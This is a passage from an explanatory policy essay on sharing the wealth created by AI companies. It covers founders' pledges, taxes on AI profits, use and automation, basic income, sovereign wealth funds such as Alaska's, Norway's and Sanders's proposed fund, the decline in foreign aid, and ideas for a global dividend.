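OpenAI's profit cap shows the risk of relying on legal force alone. It was the most binding promise any leading AI company had made about extreme profits, and it lasted six years. The parties to a contract can change it if they all agree, and the public wasn't a party to this one. The nonprofit kept a valuable stake and its power over the board in large part because state officials negotiated over its interests in 2025.

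### What $37 billion a year would change

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Pollard calls this "napkin math", but it gives a rough sense of scale.

That $37 billion equals 6% of the $617 billion that Americans gave in 2025, and would raise giving from 2.0% of GDP to 2.1%. Even if every dollar arrived and none of it replaced other donations, AI philanthropy on this scale would add about as much as one extra year of ordinary growth, since total giving grew by about $33 billion in 2025. A tenfold increase, to $370 billion, would bring American giving to about 3.2% of today's GDP.

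The money could still transform the causes that AI donors favour. Coefficient Giving, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz created, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes connected with effective altruism. Ransohoff's figure for a single year is more than four times that total.

For giving to reach $37 billion a year, donors would have to pay out faster than foundations usually do. A fifth of Anthropic at its IPO valuation and the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its 2025 valuation are worth about $430 billion together. Paying out 5% of this each year would produce $21.5 billion, and reaching $37 billion would take 8.6%. Ransohoff also counted other firms, whose owners could supply some of the difference.

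### Will the money arrive, and how soon?

Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's fund but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that he wouldn't get too excited before seeing evidence of what it does. He worries that technology leaders assume their professional skill makes them wise donors, and would like the fund to support existing, effective charities. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

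Pillai sees AI companies' philanthropy as a way to manage their reputations, because they expect people to blame them for lost jobs and for the resources that data centres use. This may well be part of the motive. The motive would matter less if the commitments were binding, since a charity can spend a donation made for selfish reasons as well as any other. But if a pledge is voluntary, the company may honour it mainly to protect its reputation.

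The historical record gives reason to doubt that founders will give away their fortunes. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Giving away billions well takes work, and Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, warns that having the money doesn't automatically lead donors to spend it.

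The value of the pledges also depends on a volatile share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which raised the value of the co-founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $120 billion. If the price fell to half its IPO level, the pledge would be worth $56 billion, even if the co-founders kept it in full. Charities connected with effective altruism have already lost one of their leading backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says that effective altruists learned not to depend too much on any one funder.

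There are some good reasons to expect AI donors to give faster than earlier ones. Soskis thinks their sense of extreme danger and great promise should make them act more urgently. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to endow a foundation meant to last a century. Anthropic's co-founders also made their pledge when they started the company, long before the shares were worth much. Donation matching gives employees a strong incentive to donate too. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, says people in AI are already giving. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and money put into a Daffy account may not reach charities right away.

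The same belief in rapid change can justify waiting. If a donor expects Anthropic's shares to rise by 30% a year, they would expect $1 million of shares to provide $2.2 million for charity after three years. The donor may find this argument just as convincing three years later. AI donors will probably give quickly if they worry more about missing a chance to prevent harm than about selling too early.

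Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so their giving in late 2026 will be weak evidence of how much they will eventually give. Some charities are already preparing for more donations. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expects much more money to follow. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment to supply many more phones, at about $15 each, to people without one. Its president, Nick Allardice, is cautiously optimistic but says he doesn't know what will happen.

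## Taxes, public ownership and direct payments from AI gains

Governments can redistribute gains from AI without relying on founders' pledges. They can tax AI companies and their owners, or take shares in the companies, and then give people cash, services or assets. In 2026 a US senator, two leading AI companies and President Trump all suggested measures of this kind, but Congress hasn't passed any of them.

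### What governments can tax

A hypothetical AI company takes in $50 billion a year and spends $60 billion. Investors are optimistic, so its market value rises from $800 billion to $1 trillion during the year, and none of its shareholders sells.

| What the government acts on | Example | Collected that year |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | 21% tax on profit | Nothing |
| Capital gains | 20% tax when shareholders sell | Nothing |
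| Use of AI | 2% charge on sales of AI services | $1 billion |
| Ownership | Transfer of 5% of the shares | Shares worth $50 billion, but no cash |

A profit tax may raise a lot of money later if the company makes large profits, but a capital gains tax may never do so, because owners can hold their shares for life and American heirs don't owe income tax on gains made before the owner died.

A charge on AI use raises money even from a company that never makes a profit. The country where the customers are can collect it, even if the data centre is abroad. But companies would pass some of the charge on to customers, and it would cost a hospital that uses AI to read scans as much as a bank that uses AI to close a call centre.

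A tax on automation would target only the bank. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which such a tax is the only policy that fully corrects companies' tendency to replace too many workers. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and AI can do the job for $20,000, saving the employer $30,000. The worker used to spend $40,000, split equally among ten companies, including the employer, that could supply the goods at almost no extra cost. By automating, the employer loses $4,000 in sales but still comes out $26,000 ahead. The other nine companies lose $36,000 between them, so the ten are $10,000 worse off as a group. Each company would still make the same decision about its own staff.

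A tax of $36,000 per replaced worker would stop this. A basic income wouldn't, because people receive it whether or not this employer automates. A 30% tax on profits wouldn't either, because it only reduces the employer's gain from $26,000 to $18,200. In the model, retraining and giving workers shares in their companies solve part of the problem.

The argument is weaker if owners spend or invest what they save on wages, since other companies then gain sales. A tax office would also struggle to identify which jobs AI had replaced, especially at a new company that never hired anyone to do them.

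### Taxing capital when wages shrink

Economists have usually advised governments to rely mainly on taxing wages and consumption. If AI erodes wage taxes and then consumption taxes, Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely mainly on taxing capital.

One traditional argument against taxing capital is that the tax compounds. If someone invests $1,000 at 5% for 30 years, it grows to about $4,320. A 30% tax on each year's return cuts the return to 3.5% and the final sum to about $2,810, which is 35% less. People may therefore save less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. The argument about wages is much weaker if machines can operate without workers, although slower investment would still mean less output to share.

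Governments can avoid much of the damage by taxing only rents, meaning profits above the ordinary return that investors need. One way is to use a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. At a tax rate of 40%, a company that invests $100 saves $40 in tax, so it puts in $60 of its own money. If the investment returns $108, the government collects $43.20 and the company keeps $64.80, which is still 8% more than it put in. If the company dominates its market and the investment returns $200, the government collects $80 and the company keeps $120, twice what it put in.

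The treasury in effect pays 40% of an investment's costs and takes 40% of its proceeds, so any investment worth making without the tax is still worth making with it. Norway has run its special tax on oil companies this way since 2022. The drawback for AI is that companies are now investing hundreds of billions of dollars, so the treasury would give up a lot of revenue before it received any return.

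Another difficulty is that, if AI systems can build more AI systems, a higher tax slows the growth of the capital being taxed. Suppose this capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest everything left after tax. With a 30% tax on the return, it grows by 14% a year, and with a 10% tax, by 18%. On 100 of capital, the higher tax raises 6 in the first year and the lower one raises 2. After about 32 years, the lower tax brings in more each year because it applies to more capital. If the return were 100%, this would take about 10 years. People who had just lost their wages couldn't wait that long, so the possibility of faster growth is a poor reason to leave AI capital almost untaxed.

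Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined how AI could affect US federal debt under various combinations of productivity growth, inequality, job losses and a rising share of income going to capital. Because nobody knows which combination will occur, they particularly value policies that work in many of them. A tax on rents does fairly well by that standard, since it collects little if AI profits disappoint and a lot if they are enormous.

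### Cash, shares, services or computing power

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, published by the research group Epoch AI, put aside how governments raise the money and sort proposals by how much control they give people over capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work.)

Voluntary giving gives people the least control over companies. A basic income also gives them very little, since they get cash and influence companies only through the politicians they elect. With a public wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. Under "universal basic capital", people own the shares themselves, receive the dividends directly and may be able to vote. People would have the most control under a scheme Trammell and Ho imagine, in which each citizen is given some valuable equipment with a switch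 to shut it down, so that people could stop production much as workers do in a strike.

The ranking comes from reasoning about incentives rather than data on how such schemes have worked. Trammell and Ho don't conclude that more control is always better. Someone with a basic income could buy shares, so the government needs a reason to make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho suggest several: people might save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership could threaten everyone's political freedom, and a large fund can make investments closed to small savers.

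Governments could also provide free services, including food and housing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "universal basic compute", a share of the computing power behind an advanced AI model that people could use, sell or donate. Its value would depend on the price of computing, so if that price fell by 90%, someone who sold their share to pay the rent would get a tenth as much.

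Cash is simpler, but a basic income large enough to live on is expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 342 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, or 13% of GDP in 2025. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends considering tying the payment to total output or capital, because growth would otherwise make the payment irrelevant. If the economy grew by 10% a year for a decade, a fixed payment would shrink to about 5% of GDP, while one tied to output would rise to about $31,000 per person a year.

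A negative income tax can support the same people with a smaller budget. It pays:

payment = guaranteed income − withdrawal rate × earnings

Under a negative income tax with a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone with no earnings receives $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000, and the payment stops at earnings of $24,000. A basic income of $12,000 combined with a 50% tax on earnings would leave both people with the same amounts. The negative income tax looks cheaper because the government doesn't send money to people and then tax it back. But the government has to know people's current earnings, because someone who loses a job in March can't wait for next year's tax return.

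*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, recommends a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the option that governments would regret least. It covers 24 policies, in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. In an essay of the same title for the new DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies on how they affect people's welfare and power over their own lives, whether they are feasible, and whether they would hold up under different futures.

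The research paper reached this result by having several AI agents evaluate the policies. This automated method makes it easy to compare many policies on the same terms, but it doesn't show how they would work in practice, and the results depend on the chosen criteria. Google would itself pay some of these taxes, although the DeepMind Institute describes its essays as conversation starters and not the company's official view.

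A trial that began in 2020 provides some direct evidence on whether people given cash stop working. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked one to two hours less a week than a comparison group who received $50 a month. This is a real drawback today, but it would matter much less if employers had already stopped needing most people's work.

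### How Alaska and Norway share oil money

Since a constitutional amendment in 1976, Alaska has put part of its oil and mineral revenue into the Permanent Fund, which invests around the world. The fund was worth $86.3 billion in February 2026 and had paid out $51.4 billion since 1977, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Each year the state can withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Averaging limits the effect of one bad stock market year on the state budget.

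Norway's oil fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* The government taxes oil profits at a marginal rate of 78% and owns large stakes in the industry. It puts the proceeds into the fund, which invests only abroad. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The government now estimates that return at 3% a year, or about $11,700 per citizen. The money pays for public services rather than direct payments to citizens.

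| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's proposed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Oil and minerals | Oil and gas | Shares in AI companies |
| Size | $86.3 billion | Over $2 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Size per person | About $117,000 | Over $390,000 | About $20,500 |
| Yearly payout | Up to 5% of a five-year average | About 3% | 5% |
| What people receive | Cash and services | Services | Cash at first |

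Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to make people stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no effect on total employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. The result is encouraging for payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, but it isn't good evidence about an income people could live on. Norway puts the money into its general budget, so the effect on people is hard to isolate.

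Alaska's politicians now fight every year over the size of the state's dividend. In 2016 the governor halved it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers and the governor could set the amount through the normal budget process. It later fell from $3,284 to $1,312 in a single year, as the Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend* reported. In 2025 it was $1,000, one of the lowest in 20 years, according to Fortune (2025). Some Alaskans spend it on a holiday, but others need it for heating and groceries.

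The fund wasn't short of money in 2025. A 5% withdrawal from its current value would be about $5,800 per resident, and a $1,000 dividend takes about a sixth of that. The rest goes mainly to schools, roads and other services. Withdrawals supply more than 66% of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Alaska Public Media (2025) reported that lawmakers also cut services significantly that year because they expected less oil revenue.

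Kevin McCabe, a Republican state legislator, objects in *How does the PFD belong to you?* that the dividend is the people's money and that the government shouldn't treat it as spare cash.

In April 2026 Alaska's House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The legislature can spend the fund's earnings reserve by a simple majority. The fund's trustees want to merge the reserve with the main fund, which would constitutionally protect 95% of the money, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. Lawmakers would still decide how to divide each year's withdrawal.

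Norway's 3% guideline isn't legally binding either, and the government exceeded it during the pandemic in 2020. But no Norwegian household gets a separate payment that politicians can visibly cut. A dividend gives voters a personal reason to defend a fund, but it also encourages politicians to promise more than the fund can afford.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with annual receipts of at least $200 million, according to Broadband Breakfast. The companies would pay in shares. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations, so that the public received a stake only in those operations.

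*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, values the fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. A 5% annual payout would come to $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. If the companies' valuations fell by half, the payment would also fall by half.

| Value of the fund | Total payout at 5% | Per person at 5% | Per person at 0.5% |
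|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 | $50 |
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $100 |
| $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,050 | $200 |

The last column is closer to what technology companies pay. In the critical essay *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that these companies reinvest most of their profits, so a 5% dividend is about ten times their usual rate. Companies must also pay the same dividend on every share of the same class. To give the fund $350 billion, they would normally have to pay out $700 billion in total, nearly six times Alphabet's pretax profit in 2024.

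The fund could instead sell 5% of its shares each year. If share prices rose by 7% a year, the fund's value would still grow slightly, but its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to influence the companies or to raise money, but can't keep doing both. This is slightly overstated, since a 30% stake still carries a lot of influence, but the two aims do conflict, and Sanders promises both.

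Sanders's office adds that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but households that had come to rely on $1,020 a year would lose half of it if prices halved. Alaska's averaging rule would spread that cut over several years but would drain the fund faster. Just after the crash, the fund would still pay out $350 billion, which would then be 10% of its value.

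Even at full value, the payment would be small compared with the wages from a lost job. A family of four would receive about $4,100 a year, while a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays about $15,100. The payment would replace lost wages only if AI companies became many times more valuable, which is also when people would be most likely to need it.

The bill would still have to pass both houses of Congress and get the president's signature. WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026) judged its near-term chances poor.

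### Offers from AI companies and the president

OpenAI has suggested a much smaller public stake, in which it and other major AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to an American wealth fund. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, its contribution would be worth $25 billion, or a one-time $73 per American. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate did the same and the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $100 a year. It is unclear whether OpenAI still supports the idea, because Cameron cites a later news report that Altman privately denied having such a plan.

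In April 2026, OpenAI also called on governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, including a tax on automated labour (City AM, *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*). These recommendations don't commit the company to pay anything.

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a basic income paid for by a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he thinks this could be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Before that, he would use tax incentives to discourage layoffs, and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise starts with expanded unemployment insurance and reserves basic income,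 wealth funds and shared equity for unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic says it is less certain about what to do in that case.

Waiting for high unemployment avoids an expensive programme that people may not need, but by then AI companies could have far more money to spend on opposing the tax. Governments could instead pass the law now and have the tax start automatically if, say, labour's share of income fell below a set level. None of these proposals has become law.

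President Trump is more interested in ownership. In 2025 he told the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a national wealth fund, and his government has since taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments. When TIME asked Trump in October about a national share in AI companies, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He hasn't published a plan that sets out how large the stakes would be or who would receive the money.

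The idea has spread to Britain, where the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in August. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) presents the fund as a way to help build AI infrastructure while sharing the wealth it produces.

### Objections to public stakes

Zuckerman doubts that AI companies have much wealth to share yet, because they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money on computing and energy. Past wealth funds mostly began with a surplus from oil or other commodities, but the United States has a budget deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. Sanders's plan avoids borrowing because the companies would hand over shares without payment. A fund that receives shares this way can also wait for profits, as long as it hasn't promised everyone $1,000 a year from the start.

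Public ownership has a clear advantage over taxation if companies can move abroad. Trammell and Ho note that a wealth fund keeps receiving dividends from a company that moves, while a government may lose the power to tax it. But the advantage is limited to companies in which the fund already holds shares, and new founders could start their companies in another country.

They would have good reason to do so if they expected the government to take half their shares as well. In theory, a one-time tax on existing shares doesn't discourage investment, because the investment has already been made, but investors would wonder whether the government might impose another. A $100 investment that returns $1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails breaks even with a 10% chance of success. If investors see a 50% chance of another 50% levy, the expected return from success falls to $750, and the investment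 needs a 13.3% chance of success. Some risky but useful projects would no longer be funded. A cash-flow tax with a rate set in advance could raise large sums while deterring fewer of these projects.

Cameron also expects the companies' value to fall as soon as the government takes a half stake in them with the stated aim of slowing AI down. That would shrink the dividend, but it isn't necessarily an argument against the bill. If AI is as dangerous as Sanders believes, the public could be better off with a slower, less profitable industry than with a larger dividend.

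That possibility creates a conflict of interest for a government that both owns and regulates AI companies. If a safety rule cut their value by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's payment would drop by about $100, and voters might blame the rule. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies welcome public stakes partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

Sanders would give the shares to an independent seven-member commission, which would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This could limit a president's control over the companies, but the public would still have a financial interest in their success, as it would if the shares carried no votes. Norway largely avoids this conflict of interest by owning small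 stakes in thousands of foreign companies that it doesn't regulate.

Norway's approach also spreads its risk, whereas Sanders's fund would depend on a few companies in one industry. If a cheap rival model destroyed their profits, the fund could lose most of its value even while the rest of the economy prospered. But some of that risk may be worth accepting, because shares in AI companies can act as insurance for people who live on their wages. If AI takes over most work, the shares will probably rise just as wages fall. If AI disappoints, the shares will do badly, but most people will still have their jobs. The insurance works only if the fund owns the companies that succeed, and some of those may not exist yet. A fund could improve its chances by gradually selling some of its original shares and buying a wide range of others, including chip makers, energy producers and businesses that profit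 from using AI.

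## Sharing with people in other countries

A national wealth fund pays only one country's citizens, and most taxes and benefits also redistribute money only within a country. The main exception is official development assistance, the grants and low-interest loans that governments give to poorer countries. Singer thinks distance makes no difference to the duty to help someone, but governments have never budgeted on that principle. Rich countries commonly spend around a fifth of GDP on social programmes at home, but in 2025 they spent only about a quarter of 1% of their national income on aid.

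### Aid since 1960

The OECD has counted aid from the main donor countries since 1960. It divides the total by gross national income, which for most donors is close to GDP. The table's figures for years before 2024 are rounded.

| Period | All main donors | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | About 0.5% | Over 0.5% |
| 1980s | About 0.34% | About 0.2% |
| Late 1990s | About 0.22% | About 0.1% |
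| 2024 | 0.34% | About 0.22% |
| 2025 | 0.26% | About 0.09% |

The donors' combined total fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD (2026).

American income per person is now about three and a half times what it was in the early 1960s, after inflation. Aid in the early 1960s was worth roughly $140 a year per American in today's money. By 2024 it was nearly $200, a larger sum but a much smaller share of income. In 2025 it dropped to about $85. If aid had kept its early-1960s share of income, it would have been around $500.

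In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly set donors a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, which the United States never accepted. Sweden, Norway and Denmark have mostly met it since the 1970s. In 2025 Norway gave 1.03%, Luxembourg 0.99%, Sweden 0.85% and Denmark 0.72%, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), and no other member of the OECD's aid committee met the target. Britain reached it in 2013 and wrote it into law two years later. Its government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and plans to cut it to 0.3% by 2027 to help pay for defence.

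If all the main donors had met the target in 2025, they would have given about $295 billion more. That is close to the $318 billion a year that Sahoo and colleagues' work implies for nearly ending extreme poverty, although donors also spend aid on many other things.

Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation, the largest drop on record. The United States, which closed its aid agency that year, cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut their aid. It was the first time the five largest donors had all made cuts in the same year.

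The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall again in 2026, by 6.9%, to 0.23% of donors' national income. By 2028 it projects a ratio of 0.21%, about as low as it has ever been. If donors held their 2025 ratios, economic growth would raise aid by 4.4% by 2028, but the report forecasts a 9.9% fall.

In 2025, donor countries spent $23 billion of this money, or 13.2%, within their own borders on refugees who had come to live there. The cuts are deep in places that rely on aid for basic services. Malawi gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, and the OECD expects donor governments' direct health aid to the country to fall by half between 2024 and 2026.

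### Why aid hasn't kept pace with income

One explanation is the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union no longer needed to buy the loyalty of poorer countries. The timing partly fits, since until now aid had fallen three years running only once, between 1992 and 1995. But the American share had already dropped by more than half between the early 1960s and the 1980s, during the Cold War.

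Strategic interests better explain who gets aid. Aid to Ukraine rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023. In 2025, including aid from European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion.

Aid grew by 38% across the oil shocks of the 1970s, and by 4.0% in 2020 while donors' economies shrank by 4.1%. In 2025 those economies grew by 1.7%, but donor governments cut aid from 0.34% to 0.26% of national income, blaming tight budgets and the cost of defence. The cut saved them eight cents for every $100 of national income, which does little for a government in serious financial trouble. Aid is easy to cut mainly because the people who lose it can't vote in the donor country.

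Voters in donor countries also misjudge how much their governments spend on aid. Americans typically guess that it takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true figure has been around 1%, and fewer of them call it excessive after pollsters tell them the true figure. This misperception probably holds aid down, but it can't explain why aid rises and falls, because Americans overestimated it just as badly in the 2000s, when Congress was increasing it.

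Some political scientists argue that countries with generous welfare states also give more abroad, because people who accept a duty to poor compatriots extend it to poor foreigners. The three Scandinavian countries that give more than 0.7% of national income in aid fit this theory, and Norwegian and Swedish donors are also unusually likely to support international charities. France fits less well, since it has spent more on social programmes than Sweden but gives far less than 0.7% in aid. The theory also doesn't explain change over time. Every country in Lindert's figures spent a much larger share of its income on social programmes in 2010 than in 1960, but the share of income that donor countries gave in aid fell.

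That difference matters for AI. As countries grew richer, their own pensioners and patients could vote for a larger share, while foreigners had to rely on goodwill or on being useful to the donor.

### Migrants and private donors

The Global Philanthropy Tracker's *Trends & Themes* (2026) compares government aid with private philanthropy and with remittances, the money migrants send home. Between 2020 and 2023, aid grew by 14% after inflation and remittances by 9%, while philanthropy shrank by 1%. The donor countries' economies grew by about 12% over those years, so private giving across borders clearly fell behind. Aid kept up largely because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and cuts since then have wiped out the gain.

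Private donors in thirty high-income countries gave $81 billion across borders in 2023. Americans gave $60 billion of that, or 0.22% of national income, about twice what their government gave in aid in 2025. Government aid fell by about $52 billion in 2025, at that year's prices. Private donors would struggle to replace that amount, because their giving would have to rise by almost two-thirds from its 2023 level. In *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow*, Ellmers (2026) is also pessimistic about other sources of finance.

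Remittances are much larger than either. The World Bank estimated that low- and middle-income countries received roughly $650 billion in remittances in 2023. The money goes straight to households, and no parliament has to approve it, but it misses families with nobody abroad, who are often the poorest. Remittances also come out of wages, so they would fall if AI lowered the pay of migrant cleaners, drivers and nurses, and higher profits at AI companies would not restore them.

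### Why AI makes the problem harder

AI profits arise mostly in the United States and China, and those two governments are best placed to tax them. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that the rivalry between the two countries strongly influences how the benefits of AI spread. A customer-service worker in Manila who lost their job to an American model would get nothing from Sanders's fund. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* notes that OpenAI's proposed fund would also give a stake only to Americans.

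Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030. Only $1.7 trillion (about 11%) would go to the Global South outside China, where most of the world's people live. Poor countries have often industrialised by making goods cheaply for export. If robots cost less than even the lowest-paid workers, companies may move that work back to their home countries, and poor countries' governments would have to support the laid-off workers on small budgets.

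Yelizarova also believes that the countries most exposed to disruption are often the least able to cope with it. Poor countries are certainly less able to cope, but so far they look less exposed. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, by Roy, cites a World Bank finding that the share of jobs at risk of automation by generative AI is over three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones. More people in poorer countries do farm work, such as weeding, that a language model can't do. Robots could change this, and the export jobs that poor countries most want are more vulnerable than farm work.

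Low exposure also means people gain less. In early 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, according to the UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend*, and the gap was widening.

### A global dividend

The Windfall Trust, where Yelizarova was a founding researcher, wants to build a worldwide safety net against job losses from AI. It mainly proposes a fund that would invest part of the wealth from AI and make regular payments to individuals. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the assets would belong to all of humanity, and payments would start with the poorest people and reach better-off people as the fund grew. The campaign group Equal Right proposes something similar in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, partly because AI companies collected their training data from all over the world.

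Yelizarova wants people to have a legal claim to the payments, so that politicians can't cut them as they have in Alaska. Her model is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who share casino revenue with their members. Members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year under tribal law, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up. A claim that people can sell is riskier. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many needed cash and sold them cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs.

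The fund's money could come from several sources. Yelizarova thinks a windfall clause alone would be too easy to evade. The fund could instead own shares in AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers, if it got them before they became too expensive. AI developers could require firms that automate much of their workforce to pay into the fund in return for access to the best models. But a developer that dropped this requirement would win customers from its rivals. Governments could also give the fund part of the revenue from a tax on AI profits.

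Suppose AI companies made a combined pretax profit of $1 trillion a year, about eight times Alphabet's in 2024, and shared 1% of it equally among the world's 8.3 billion people. Each person would get $1.20 a year from that $10 billion. GiveDirectly spends more than ten times that on each phone it supplies so that people can receive money.

| Combined profit | 1% of it | Per person, worldwide | Per person, 800 million poorest | Share of profit needed to raise $318 billion |
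|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1.20 | $12.50 | 32% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $12 | $125 | 3.2% |

Paying the poorest first makes each payment about ten times as large, since roughly a tenth of humanity lives in extreme poverty. But it gives up the simple principle that everyone owns an equal share, at least for the first years. Even a dividend of $1 a day for everyone would cost $3 trillion a year, so a fund on that scale makes sense only if AI becomes far more profitable than any industry has been.

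### Cheap access to AI

Companies could share AI itself instead of the proceeds. Serving one more user costs a developer little compared with training the model, so free access could be worth more to a clinic or a school than it costs the company to provide. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* suggests concentrating on uses that help poor countries develop. *Who Will Benefit From the AI Revolution?* (Miliband, 2026) similarly argues that the technology making people rich in Silicon Valley can also help the least fortunate.

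The mobile-money service M-Pesa, which lifted an estimated 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty, is an encouraging precedent, but it works on a basic phone. The World Bank warns that AI will help poor countries only if they have electricity, internet connections, data systems and skills, and many of their governments are already deep in debt. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* therefore advises them to help local businesses adopt AI and to be wary of expensive industrial policies.

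Whoever provides access to AI can also take it away. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. A hospital that relied on one of those models for diagnoses would have lost it without warning. Cash already in someone's account is harder to take back. The US government also can't switch off models that people download and run themselves, but for the same reason nobody can withdraw them from a user who builds weapons with them.

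### Taxes where people use AI

A government can tax what foreign companies sell to its people without a donor's permission. Several countries, including Britain and France, already charge a few per cent on the local revenue of large digital companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on the outline of a plan to reassign some taxing rights to the countries where customers live. Those countries would be able to tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of revenue.

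If an AI company had $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit, the first $10 billion of profit would be exempt, and a quarter of the other $30 billion would be $7.5 billion. A country with 2% of the company's sales could tax 2% of that $7.5 billion, or $150 million. At a 25% rate, it would collect $37.5 million. A simple 3% charge on the company's $2 billion of sales in that country would raise $60 million.

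Such taxes would suit India or Brazil better than Malawi. A country whose people bought $10 million of AI services would collect only $300,000 from a 3% tax, and the tax would make those services more expensive for the few businesses using them. The United States also opposes such taxes. It abandoned the 2021 plan in January 2025 and has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. Canada dropped its own digital tax that June to keep trade talks going.

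### Who would have to agree

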